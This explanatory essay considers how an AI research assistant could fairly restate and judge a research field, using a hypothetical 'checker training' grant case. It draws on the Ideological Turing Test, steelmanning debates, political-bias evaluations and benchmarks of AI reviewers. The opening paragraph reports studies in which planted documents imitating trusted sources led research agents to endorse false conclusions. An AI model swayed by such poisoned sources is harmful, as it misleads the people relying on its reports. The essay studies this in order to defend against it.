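Critics can also be wrong, and agents sometimes accept their claims. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted documents that supported false conclusions and imitated trustworthy sources. Research agents sometimes endorsed those conclusions in their reports, and defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that agents don't reliably check the underlying records when one plausible document directly states a conflicting answer. A confident post titled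 "Checker training is dead" might therefore influence an assistant's verdict more than the tables of results that contradict it.

These experiments used controversial public issues or planted falsehoods, and many of the models are now old. Nobody seems to have measured how much a current assistant's view of a research field changes after it reads only that field's critics.

Until someone does, the assistant could read each objection together with its latest reply before moving on to the next. It could then draft its recommendation in two separate sessions from the same sources, starting with the critics in one and the founders in the other. If it recommends the grant in one draft and opposes it in the other, the officer should see both drafts and the objection that made the difference.

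## Restating a field's position so that its members accept it

The assistant has to state what the founders of checker training believe before it weighs any objection. If it gets their position wrong, drafting the recommendation twice won't help the officer, because both drafts will start from that mistake. People who write about argument disagree over what a good statement of a position looks like.

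### Three ways to state one claim

In their 2025 post, the founders claimed only that a checking model can keep up with a stronger model on tasks that break into small steps. Suppose the reason they gave was that a short step is about equally easy to check no matter how capable the model that wrote it is. The assistant could present this claim in three ways.

| Standard | What the assistant writes | How to check it |
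|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | "In 2025 the founders withdrew their general prediction. They now make it only for tasks that break into small steps." | Compare it with the post |
| Ideological Turing Test | "We were wrong about long tasks, where a mistake can hide in the whole. But a short step stays easy to check even when a much more capable model wrote it." | See whether the founders take it for their own |
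| Steelman | "Even a checker that misses most mistakes is useful, because a model that can't tell which ones it will catch has a reason to avoid them all." | Ask whether the argument is sound |

An accurate report may not show any understanding, since the assistant could have copied it from the post. To pass the Ideological Turing Test, the assistant also has to know the founders' reasons, which would help the officer predict what the group will do with the money. The steelman may be the best argument for funding research on checkers, but nobody in the group has made it. If the assistant attributes it to the founders, the officer may expect a study of deterrence and get one about small steps.

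### Where the test and Rapoport's rules come from

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in a 2011 Econlib post. Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this and suggested testing it. Krugman would join five libertarian social scientists in a chat room, where libertarian readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Caplan would take the same test among five liberals.

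Caplan also thought the test mattered for deciding who is right. If someone can explain a position correctly and still rejects it, that is some evidence against the position. By the same reasoning, the officer learns little when an assistant rejects a programme it can't explain.

Psychologists had tried something similar decades earlier. According to another post on Econlib, Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) asked student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical member of each side would endorse. Other students then accepted or rejected the statements meant to represent their own side. Both hawks and doves rejected these statements more often when an opponent had written them than when someone on their own side had.

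Rapoport's rules are advice for critics, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) gives them in Dennett's wording:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
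3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Younis (2026) points out in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that people sometimes confuse the first rule with steelmanning. The rule requires a clearer statement of the argument, not a stronger argument. But gratitude is a loose check, because the founders might also thank the assistant for the deterrence argument. It is safer to ask them whether they already believed it.

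### The dispute over steelmanning

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger considers steelmanning useful in a few situations but a bad habit in most arguments. Bensinger writes that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that substituting a better belief makes the real one harder to see. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky's complaint that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a steelman is usually weaker than the real argument, presumably because the critic never learned the real one. Bensinger would keep steelmanning for brainstorming, but thinks people in conversation should aim to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests on substance, not on jargon or style.

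Zack Davis took the opposite view in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis usually wants to learn about the world rather than about someone else's picture of it. Repairing a faulty criticism of Davis's ideas may expose a real weakness in them, while rebutting it would teach Davis nothing. Programmers routinely do this kind of repair when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before they speak, because that would make it harder to hear about mistakes. However, Davis would ask someone who keeps misrepresenting the other side to restate its position.

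A commenter on Davis's post suggested that steelmanning suits positions, while the test suits dealings with particular people. This division works well for the officer, who needs to know both what the group believes and whether research on checkers is worth funding. A steelman doesn't show what the group believes. But a good argument for funding the research counts no matter who thought of it, so the assistant can include the deterrence argument if it adds that the founders have never made it.

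Davis is also right that the outsiders whose experiments defeated the checker didn't owe the founders a sympathetic summary. Their results would stand even if they had misunderstood the programme. An assistant that judges the whole programme has a greater duty to understand the founders' position, because its verdict is about that position and will be wrong if it misunderstands it.

A steelman that the assistant presents as the field's own view can also be unfair to the field's critics, as the defence of Eric Cantor was to the interviewer. For example, the rival group's failed replication is a serious problem for the claim that checkers catch mistakes, but much less of one for the deterrence argument, which can hold even if checkers miss most mistakes. A report that opened with the deterrence argument would make the rival group seem to have missed the point.

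The assistant might also credit one camp's strong argument to another. In 2023 Richard Ngo defended interpretability on the grounds that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science. That would be a poor summary of why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind continued its work in 2025, because the team had by then decided to test its progress on concrete tasks.

### How well people and models restate a position

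Studies disagree about how well people restate views they oppose. For *The straw man effect* (2022), Yeomans paid American supporters and opponents of Obamacare to play an imitation game in which they described the most common arguments on both sides. They had limited success at imitating their opponents and at telling real arguments from imitations. The imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. Politically sophisticated participants were better at representing their own side but not the other, so expertise in a rival approach may not help someone describe checker training.

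A study with 1,648 participants had a more encouraging result, which one of its authors describes in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. The researchers randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words explaining either why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans, and both sides imitated each other convincingly. The different tasks may explain much of the difference in results. Most Americans have heard hundreds of people say why they vote as they do, and 100 words give a writer few chances to make a mistake. Describing a research programme is probably closer to Yeomans's task, since the writer has to know which arguments its members use.

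Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, used the test to measure open-mindedness on three divisive topics in Britain. According to a second-hand summary, Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, impostors passed 54–71% of the time, and those who passed were less likely to rate their opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational.

Nobody seems to have run the test on AI summaries of a research field. The nearest evidence comes from philosophy. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethics and had models work out the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and extra claims. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

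Much of the shortfall came from the format. When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises an argument had, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions, and the other models they reported improved by similar amounts. The scores are rough, since the LLM judge agreed only moderately with a human rater and no human experts took the test for comparison.

The most worrying result for a research assistant is that removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores on finding conclusions, and often raised them. The models seem to have learned these famous arguments in training. Relying on memory works for ethics, where the standard arguments change slowly. But an assistant that restated checker training from memory would probably give the founders' 2023 prediction, even if it had been given the 2025 post.

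### What political even-handedness tests can measure

Developers have done much more to measure fairness between political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviours the company wants from Claude, including passing the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Anthropic also trains for even-handedness. Its evaluation, Paired Prompts, gives a model two requests for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and an essay in favour of a Republican one.

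Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

- *Even-handedness:* whether both answers are equally helpful, deep and well supported.
- *Opposing perspectives:* whether an answer acknowledges the other side through counterarguments or caveats.
- *Refusals:* whether the model declines to help.

Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 89% and the two Claude models at 94% and 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers. A model can score high on even-handedness while rarely acknowledging opposing views, because two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed by this measure. Many prompts also asked for persuasion, which doesn't call for caveats.

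These figures date from November 2025 and are a poor guide to today's models. The comparison was also uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included advice on even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt.

On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This agreement doesn't establish that the grades were accurate, since models can miss the same things.

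According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, when grading, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was neutral but empty, for instance because it only called the issue complex. Claude graded such pairs as failing. A grader like GPT-5 might therefore accept "researchers hold a range of views on checker training" as a fair summary.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias, including expressing personal political opinions and covering one side more than the other.

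Average bias scores were low. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Charged wording increased bias, more so in liberal questions than in conservative ones. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation because it involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. A research assistant depends most on those systems.

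Neither evaluation involves asking people who hold a view whether they recognise the model's version of it. A model could describe both parties in terms that neither would accept and still score well on even-handedness, as long as the two descriptions were equally detailed.

The symmetry of Paired Prompts is a bigger problem for research. Anthropic builds its pairs so that equal treatment is the right answer, but a field and its critics may not have equal evidence. The founders have conceded that checkers fall behind stronger models on tasks in general, so the assistant shouldn't defend the old prediction as strongly as the criticism. To make the two cases equally strong, it would have to pad the defence or hold back on the criticism.

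OpenAI's method of varying the wording is easier to transfer. A developer could begin the officer's question with "Can you confirm that checker training fails?" in one run and "Can you confirm that checker training works?" in another. The two reports should describe the founders' position the same way and reach the same verdict. This test works even when all the evidence is on one side.

### Does a fair statement create false balance?

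Stating every position carefully and sympathetically may make weak positions look stronger than they are. If the founders had no results at all, a page setting out their hopes followed by a page of criticism would still look like a debate between equals. *Don't Feed The Trolls* adds that taking bad arguments seriously takes time and can encourage people to make more of them.

This is a good objection to steelmanning, and to charity if charity means crediting people with better arguments than they have. It has less force against accurate restatement. A fair restatement of a weak case includes its weakness, so the assistant would write that the founders have no results yet and explain why they expect some. It can do this in two sentences, because a fair restatement doesn't require equal space.

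The restatement also comes before the verdict and needn't soften it. Rapoport's fourth rule restricts when a critic may start criticising but doesn't limit how harsh the criticism can be. A reviewer who writes "The founders believe short steps stay easy to check, but they have not shown this for any task that matters" has treated the founders fairly and still given a reason to refuse the grant.

Younis's experiments give this reply some support. In three experiments with 200 participants each, people read exchanges in which two speakers argued for different charities. The second speaker restated the first one's case accurately, distorted it or skipped it. Restating it accurately did not significantly change how persuasive the second speaker was, compared with skipping it. However, the speakers didn't rebut what they had restated, and choosing a charity is different from judging a research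 programme.

Distorting the first speaker's case didn't make the second speaker significantly less persuasive either. It did lower trust by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and perceived reasonableness by about 0.7, compared with accurate restatement. But the participants had just read the original argument and could see the distortion. The officer hasn't read the founders' post, so a distorted summary might not lower the officer's opinion of the assistant. Developers therefore can't rely on users' ratings to catch distorted summaries.

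Language models may be easier to sway than Younis's participants. Triedman and Shmatikov found that one dissenting argument could sometimes reverse a model's verdict, so restating the founders' case might sway an assistant towards it. A developer could check by giving the assistant the same evidence with either the full restatement or a one-line version. If the verdict changes, the wording of the restatement is influencing it.

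### Testing restatements on a field's own members

A direct test would ask several people who work in the field to each write a 300-word summary of what the field currently claims, why its members believe it and what they consider its worst unsolved problem. The assistant would write summaries from the same instructions. Other people in the field would then each read one human summary and one by the assistant, unlabeled and in random order. They would guess which was the assistant's and mark anything in either that they would correct.

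Judges could recognize the assistant by its style. When the libertarian Ilya Somin tried to write as a liberal in 2011, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), Somin attributed this partly to readers knowing he had written it and partly to his using too little aggressive rhetoric. In the insider test, an editor could rewrite all the summaries in the same plain style and have the human authors confirm that the meaning hadn't changed. Judges should also give a reason for each guess, so that the researchers can distinguish guesses based on outdated content from those based on machine-like style.

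With two summaries, a judge who guesses at random will be right 50% of the time. Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a true rate of 60%, which is a modest difference. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of guesses they need is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

To detect a rate of 70%, they would need only about 47.

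These numbers are correct only if the guesses are independent, but some judges will be better than others. If each judge makes ten guesses and the correlation between guesses by the same judge is 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. That makes about 281 guesses, or 29 judges. Some summaries will also be easier to spot than others, so it would be better to simulate the whole design first. Younis did this for the experiments on restatement, allowing for differences between participants and between exchanges.

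The researchers should also decide beforehand what counts as passing, because a small study can miss a real difference. They might require the 95% confidence interval for the judges' success rate to lie entirely below 60%. If 29 judges made ten guesses each and were right half the time, the interval would be about 43–57%, and the assistant would pass. With eight judges making five guesses each, the interval would extend at least 15 points either way, which is too wide to be conclusive. A field like checker training may not have many more than eight people who could act as judges.

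In a field that small, the corrections will be more informative than the guesses. Insiders also correct each other, so the researchers should count corrections to the human summaries too. When Younis asked people to rate how accurately a speaker had restated an argument, even the faithful versions averaged only 4.9 out of 7. The researchers should therefore measure how many more corrections the assistant's summaries receive than the insiders' own, particularly corrections marked "outdated" or "missing". An assistant that had overlooked the 2025 post would receive more of both kinds.

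Insiders are best placed to know what they believe, but they may also want to remove an embarrassing fact, so the assistant shouldn't automatically accept every correction they make. If the founders object to the sentence "we now expect this only for short steps", the assistant should normally change it, but if they object to "a rival group could not repeat the 2023 result", they should have to point to evidence.

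An assistant could also pass the test by combining sentences from the field's own abstracts. Caplan's chat room makes this harder than a written summary does, because the judges can ask follow-up questions. For checker training, a good question would be what result would make the founders give up on small steps.

Fields with rival camps need a separate test for each camp. In interpretability, the assistant would write one summary for researchers who still hope to understand whole networks, such as Leo Gao, and another for those who share the Nanda team's pragmatic approach. Each camp would judge its own summary, and both would correct a third that describes their disagreement. The assistant should have to pass with every camp, since a good average could hide one camp's rejection. This requires about 29 judges per camp. Each camp could also write the other's summary, to test whether the assistant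 does better than a human rival.

Nobody will recruit 29 judges for a single grant. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, says that critics almost never follow the first rule and that doing so often isn't worth the effort, but that it is very valuable for readers who want a quick first impression of a debate. The officer is one of those readers. With little effort, the assistant could draft a one-page statement of each side's position, leaving out its verdict. The officer could send these statements to the founders and the rival group and ask what they would change. The final report could then list the corrections the assistant rejected and explain why.

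## Measuring whether a critique is fair and sound

The founders of checker training can tell the officer whether the assistant has stated their position correctly, but they are poor judges of its objections to that position. The officer could ask another language model to check the objections, which makes sense only if models can tell good research and arguments from bad.

### How well models judge research

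The test closest to the officer's problem is in *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

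Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert performance. Models scored between about 41% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, did better than luck could easily explain, and only narrowly. It scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest.

Before discussion, the researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements they could rely on, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. The 77% is higher still because the benchmark leaves out pairs with similar scores.

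Recordings of the discussions show why experts disagreed. The most common reason (23%) was that they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, the same problem the officer's assistant had.

Some of the models' mistakes came from how the test presented the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs prompted by the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

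Judging one argument may be easier than judging a whole proposal. People who will never agree on whether a moral theory is right can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a dataset called LMCA on this idea. It pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, and experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

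- *Centrality:* how important the part of the position under attack is.
- *Strength:* how far the attack succeeds.
- *Correctness:* how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity:* how unambiguous it is after careful reading.
- *Dead weight:* how much of it is beside the point.
- *Single issue:* how far it keeps to one problem.
- *Overall:* how good it is as a whole.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains the hidden "ought", since calling all her beliefs true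 endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts gave that critique at least 0.95.

The experts sometimes disagreed about whether a position had already "priced in" a critique, meaning that anyone who held the position would know the point and accept it. After they had discussed about 50 critiques for seven to eight hours, three large disagreements remained, and one was of this kind. The same question comes up with checker training. The founders' narrower 2025 claim already allows for the objection that checkers fall behind on long tasks, but their 2023 prediction did not.

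*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and splits the rest between a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score that August, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

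Models seem better at rating arguments than at picking proposals, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Picking a proposal involves predicting what will work, and the experts in TASTE also disagreed most about that.

Even a perfect score on LMCA would not have prevented the officer's first bad report. The judge receives the position text and doesn't have to check whether anyone still holds the position. Given the founders' 2023 prediction and the two outside experiments, it would correctly rate the objection as strong and central.

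Models can also come close to experts when they rate whole papers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with paid expert evaluators from The Unjournal, an open review platform, on 57 papers in economics and social science. Models and experts rated each paper on the same seven criteria and wrote critiques. GPT-5 Pro's rankings of overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as the experts' agreed with each other.

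The Unjournal publishes its reviews, so the models' training data may include some of them. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes a plan to rule this out by using papers whose reviews weren't public yet.

The models also used a narrower range of scores than the experts and varied in how many of the experts' concerns they identified. A model can therefore give a paper the same score as an expert but miss the problem that worried the expert.

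### What machine-written critiques contain

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. The scientists found 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the best human. However, all three models made a larger share of incorrect criticisms, with between 82% and 86% correct, compared with 92% for the best human.

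The scientists' most common complaint was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. Outsiders are sometimes right to question a field's custom, but a fair critic would at least mention that it exists.

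In 37 of the 260 comments about weaknesses, the scientist pointed out that the paper contained what the model had called missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation for doing so. If models overlook answers in the document they are reviewing, they will probably overlook answers in other papers or on forums even more often.

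A model can also fill its critique with points that everyone already knows. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) report in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* that models simply asked for a paper's limitations often give generic ones, such as dataset bias, or repeat what its authors wrote. Their system uses several agents, one of which reads papers that cite the target. It improved coverage of known limitations by 15.5% with GPT-4o mini but by only 4.4% with a small Llama model, though both models are now old.

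When the assistant judges a research field, it is often useful for it to repeat limitations that the authors stated, because these are self-critiques and the officer should hear about them. The same repetition is a fault in a reviewer, whose job is to find what the authors missed. The assistant does wrong only if it presents a stated limitation as its own discovery. It also needs to look beyond the papers. Al Azher and colleagues collected 2,700 machine-learning papers and found six or seven limitations in the average paper, plus another 10 to 12 in the published reviews.

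*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tests whether models can find limitations that the authors did not state. Its benchmark has 1,905 such limitations for 414 papers, about half from peer reviews and half from later papers that cite the work. Five "skeptic" agents each look for one kind of problem, such as conclusions that are too broad or methods that nobody could reproduce. Another agent defends the authors, and the skeptic must then revise or withdraw its claim. Finally, a panel checks the remaining claims.

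The system's first ten claims covered 36.1% of the listed limitations, with a precision of 40.3%. A single skeptic without the debate covered nearly as many (32.6%), but its precision was only 22.5%. The system therefore helped mainly by producing fewer bad objections. However, its defender reads only the paper under review, so if the system reviewed the 2023 papers on checker training, the defender could not mention the founders' 2025 post.

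Asking several assistants adds less variety than asking several people. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism of the same paper from another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of comparisons between AI reviewers and 3% of comparisons between human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms but made the same point as only 46% of them.

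Reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, are also becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in each review, then measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. The average number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

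Use of language models probably explains part of the rise. In those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector also can't reliably show who thought of a criticism, because it flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished.

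### A scorecard for verdicts on a field

All these tests give the model a paper, a proposal or a position to judge. None measures whether a report on a whole field has found the field's self-critiques, or whether it deals with the replies to them. The scorecard below is a new, proposed way to measure both, and nobody has yet tried it on real reports.

Experts first list the field's important self-critiques as of a fixed date, with a source and the latest known reply for each. A grader then calculates five shares from the report. The last column continues the officer's case with invented numbers.

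| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critique recall | Listed self-critiques that the report names ÷ all listed self-critiques | 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 |
| Faithful attribution | Self-critiques that it states correctly ÷ those it names | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 |
| Currency | Positions presented as current that the field still holds ÷ all positions presented as current | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 |
| Ignored replies | The report's objections that leave out a known published reply ÷ all its objections | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
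| New objections | The report's objections with no known earlier version ÷ all its objections | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 |

Suppose experts on checker training list 12 self-critiques and the report names seven. It states five correctly and gets two wrong. One error is the claim that a rival group "disproved" a 2023 result, when the group had only failed to repeat it. The other is crediting the founders with the workshop paper's finding about writing style. The officer therefore receives a correct version of only five of the 12 (0.42).

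In three of the report's eight objections of its own, the assistant ignores a known reply. For example, it objects that checkers react to style more than to mistakes, but doesn't mention the founders' later test. The assistant can mention a reply without accepting it. If it had described the test and explained why it was too small to settle the matter, the objection would not count as ignoring a reply.

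Two of the eight objections are new. This share has no ideal value. Kim and colleagues found that 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing that a human reviewer had written, and 82% of those were correct. A new objection may therefore be a real contribution, but insiders may also have never raised it because it rests on a misunderstanding. The measure is most useful for checking a report's claims to originality. If the assistant calls five objections new and the experts can find earlier versions of three, it has misled the officer.

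Even when currency is 0.90, the whole verdict may depend on the one outdated position if that position is the founders' 2023 prediction. The grader should therefore mark which positions the verdict relies on.

Unlike SmoothScore, critique recall also counts sources that a report should have cited. The corrections that a field's members make in the insider test could serve as grades for faithful attribution.

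Recall in a single field is too imprecise for comparing assistants. If an assistant finds seven of 12 self-critiques, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 0.32 to 0.81. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true recalls of 0.58 and 0.68, a developer would need about 360 self-critiques for each assistant, or 30 fields with 12 each. Testing both assistants on the same fields would reduce this number, but it would increase if the self-critiques within a field tend to be equally hard to find.

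### Who writes the list, and for which camp

A list of criticisms by one expert would mostly reflect that expert. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when two human reviewers read the same paper, the second made only about 26% of the first one's criticisms. The reviewers weren't trying to be exhaustive, and they were judging a single paper rather than a field, but the overlap is low enough that relying on one expert's list seems risky.

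It would be better for several experts to write lists independently and then discuss the differences. Some should come from outside the founders' group, since the founders might leave out the failed replication. All of them should write without help from a language model. Otherwise the list may contain mainly criticisms that models generate easily, and assistants will get high recall for finding those.

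The experts then have to decide what to do with critiques that only one of them considers important. Keeping only the critiques they agree on would make the list more reliable, as filtering did in TASTE, but it could remove a minority's best point. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) holds that several assessments of an argument can be valid at once and favours datasets that keep each person's ratings separate. Developers could likewise keep each expert's list separate and calculate recall against each one as well as the combined list.

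The individual lists would also provide a human baseline. If a typical expert names only half of what the others list, an assistant with a recall of 0.58 is doing well. If the assistant finds a genuine self-critique that every expert forgot, the experts should add it to the list and rescore all the reports.

Not all self-critiques matter equally. Suppose the experts give the three major critiques of the 12 a weight of 3 each and the nine minor ones a weight of 1 each, for a total of 18. A report that names seven minor critiques and no major ones has a weighted recall of 7 ÷ 18, or 0.39, compared with an unweighted recall of 0.58. The weights are open to dispute, so the developer should publish both figures.

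Rival camps cause a similar problem. Suppose eight of the 12 self-critiques come from the founders and their collaborators, and four come from the rival group. A report that names seven of the first eight and none of the other four still has a recall of 0.58. Averaging the two camps' recalls lowers the score to (0.875 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.44. But this weights every camp equally, so a camp of two researchers would affect the score as much as a camp containing everyone else in the field.

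No choice of weights avoids this, so the simplest solution is to publish recall separately for each camp. Readers could then see, for example, that a report on interpretability covered the criticisms made by Nanda's team but missed those from researchers who share Gao's more ambitious aims. Somebody would still have to decide who belongs to which camp, and co-authorship would be a rough guide.

### Why high recall can accompany a bad verdict

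An assistant can name all 12 self-critiques and still give the officer bad advice. It might recommend the grant because the founders have answered nine and only three remain open. But the count is irrelevant if one of the open critiques is that nobody can repeat the group's main result. The assistant might also list a criticism and then ignore it, as Zhang and Li's agents sometimes did with their data.

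The easiest way to raise recall is to make more criticisms. Results on PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their ratings, suggest that this can lower precision a lot or not at all. Recall here is the share of the best human criticisms that an AI reviewer also makes, and precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms of each paper instead of five, recall rose from 27% to 42% and precision stayed around 95%. A rival tool averaged nearly 19 criticisms per paper and had a similar recall (41%), but its precision was only 58%.

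The scorecard would detect some padding by checking for ignored replies, but it would miss a long list of complaints that are true but trivial. The grader could therefore read only the report's summary or its first ten objections, as *Tree-of-Concerns* does with claims. The officer is unlikely to read much further.

A developer could test whether a self-critique affects the verdict by giving the assistant two versions of the record. In one, the replication fails and nobody responds. In the other, the rival group later repeats the result successfully. An assistant that uses the evidence should favour the grant more in the second version. If it gives the same recommendation for the same reasons in both, it probably isn't using what it found.

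Grading the verdict would be harder, because the experts may disagree about whether the group deserves the money. LMCA offers some hope that they can still agree on the reasons. After discussion, its raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

Low recall doesn't always mean a bad verdict either. A report that names only the failed replication would have a recall of 0.08 and could still give the officer the one fact that matters. But the officer couldn't tell it from a report whose AI assistant happened to stop searching at the right moment.

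### Whether a language model can grade the report

In the example, a human grader has to check 12 self-critiques, ten positions and eight objections. Rating a short critique for LMCA took about 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the 30 checks would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours per report, so developers will want an LLM judge to do most of the grading.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested such judges by editing reports and working records from research agents, one passage at a time, to introduce a known fault, such as an omitted piece of evidence. They then had 14 models score the original and the edited version, and counted a judge as right only if it gave the original a higher score. The best results were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in using tools and 47.5% for faults in the final report. The judges often failed to mark down a report with a fault in it,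 but ties counted as failures, so these figures don't mean that they did worse than coin-flipping.

Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But the scientists called most of the criticisms correct, so a judge that accepted almost everything would also have agreed with them often. Planted faults are a harder test and closer to what the scorecard needs, because the grader has to notice when something is wrong or missing.

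Judges are more accurate when they answer narrower questions. When the judges in *Time to REFLECT* looked at one passage at a time, with a list of criteria, GPT-5.4's accuracy on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. The scorecard already consists of narrow questions, such as "Does this passage state self-critique number four?" It may also help to show the judge graded examples from the same field. Cooper and colleagues found that a model rated new critiques fairly accurately after it had seen three rated critiques of the same position. Examples were less reliable in TASTE, where some models used them to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

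Critique recall is probably the easiest measure to automate, because the judge only has to decide whether two passages make the same point. GPT-5.4 did this correctly for 92.7% of the pairs Kim and colleagues labelled by hand. It missed about 13% of true matches and wrongly matched about 3% of the other pairs.

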